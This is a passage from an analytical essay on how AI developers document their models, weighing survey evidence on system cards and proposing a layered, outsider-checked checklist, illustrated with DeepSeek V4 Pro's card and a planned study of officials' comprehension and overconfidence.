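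This supports the view that documents written by technical people mostly serve technical people. Among those who had heard of system cards, users also rated them less useful than builders did (69 versus 80 out of 100). Smith and colleagues want developers to present the same information in forms that other people can use, not to write fewer documents.

The survey is less informative about policymakers. With 56 of them, the margin of error on the 49% would be about 13 points even in a random sample, so it is not clear that they were less satisfied than builders. The sample was not random. The researchers recruited 290 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 110 through their own professional networks. The policymakers came mainly from those networks and from referrals by earlier participants. Someone who knows an AI researcher has probably read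 more about AI than a typical minister, so 49% may well be too high for governments as a whole. The paper is inconsistent about whether most builders came from Prolific or from the networks. Everyone had to speak English, and about two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa.

Many participants also did not know what was available. For independent audits, 121 of the 400 could not say, and the researchers left such answers out of the calculation.

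More importantly, the survey measured people's satisfaction, not their understanding. A policymaker might be happy with a model card after mistaking a test score for a guarantee of safety, or dissatisfied because she understood how much was missing.

When users imagined asking a chatbot about a long-lasting headache, 44% ranked limits on what it should be used for among the three most useful kinds of information, compared with 12% when they imagined asking a simple factual question. Developers writing a short summary for a health department should therefore probably begin with what the model is not suitable for.

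### Objections to an AI checklist

Developers could treat an AI checklist as a box-ticking exercise. For example, DeepSeek could fill in 19 of the 20 rows in the short energy checklist today, but its entry for "data sources" would be "page 24", which lists four broad categories and names no dataset.

Outsiders could grade the answers, as the AI Accountability Lab does for training data summaries. Grades show readers which answers lack substance, but there is little evidence that they lead developers to write better ones.

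Developers also write the answers themselves. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, and CAISI got a less flattering result with different ones. Small mistakes can also slip through. The card's "updated" date is three days before its publication date, and DeepSeek gives the smaller V4 model 285 billion weights in the card but 284 billion in the report. These mistakes are harmless, but readers can't catch similar ones in figures that only DeepSeek can check.

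Outsiders can repeat tests of a model's abilities, but they can't check its data sources or filtering without the developer's records. A checklist could at least mark each answer as checked by an outsider, checkable but not yet checked, or supported only by the developer's word. For V4 Pro, most of the answers about data would fall in the last group.

Length is a problem too. Few ministers will read a 60-page report, and adding a checklist makes the pile of documents longer. Cao and colleagues' answer for energy studies was to offer information in layers, and it should work for AI as well. The top layer for V4 Pro might read:

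> DeepSeek V4 Pro answers questions, writes text and code, and carries out tasks with software tools. Its scores depend on the reasoning mode. In one maths contest, it scored 95% in the slowest mode and 32% in the fastest. It is weaker at condensing long documents. DeepSeek's technical report has no section on safety tests. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards, and DeepSeek can't see how they use it or require them to install a fix.

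Every sentence could link to a page in the checklist, and the checklist could link to the full report. This seems likely to help but, as with the energy checklist, direct evidence is lacking.

The most serious worry is that good documents could make people too confident, because a tidy page of answers looks like proof that someone has dealt with the problems. Smith and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which charts from popular tools for explaining AI models often gave even data scientists a false sense of security.

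Layers and outside checks would not show whether readers understand the statement, because a reader can misunderstand even a short and accurate one. Researchers would have to test comprehension directly, by asking factual questions of officials who had read the statement and officials who had not. The questions could include whether DeepSeek could withdraw the model if it proved dangerous, whether CAISI's results apply to the version now on offer, and whether winning or tying 63% of 30 tasks shows that V4 Pro is better than Opus 4.6.

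The officials should also say how sure they are of each answer, because then the researchers could calculate:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of correct answers

If officials are 80% sure of their answers on average but only 55% are right, they are overconfident by 25 points. If reading a statement raised their accuracy to 65% and their confidence to 95%, they would have learned something, but their overconfidence would have grown to 30 points.

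Such a study would need more policymakers than Smith and colleagues found. If half the officials answered a question correctly without the statement and 70% did with it, researchers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A government that already trains its staff to use AI could recruit that many from its own courses.
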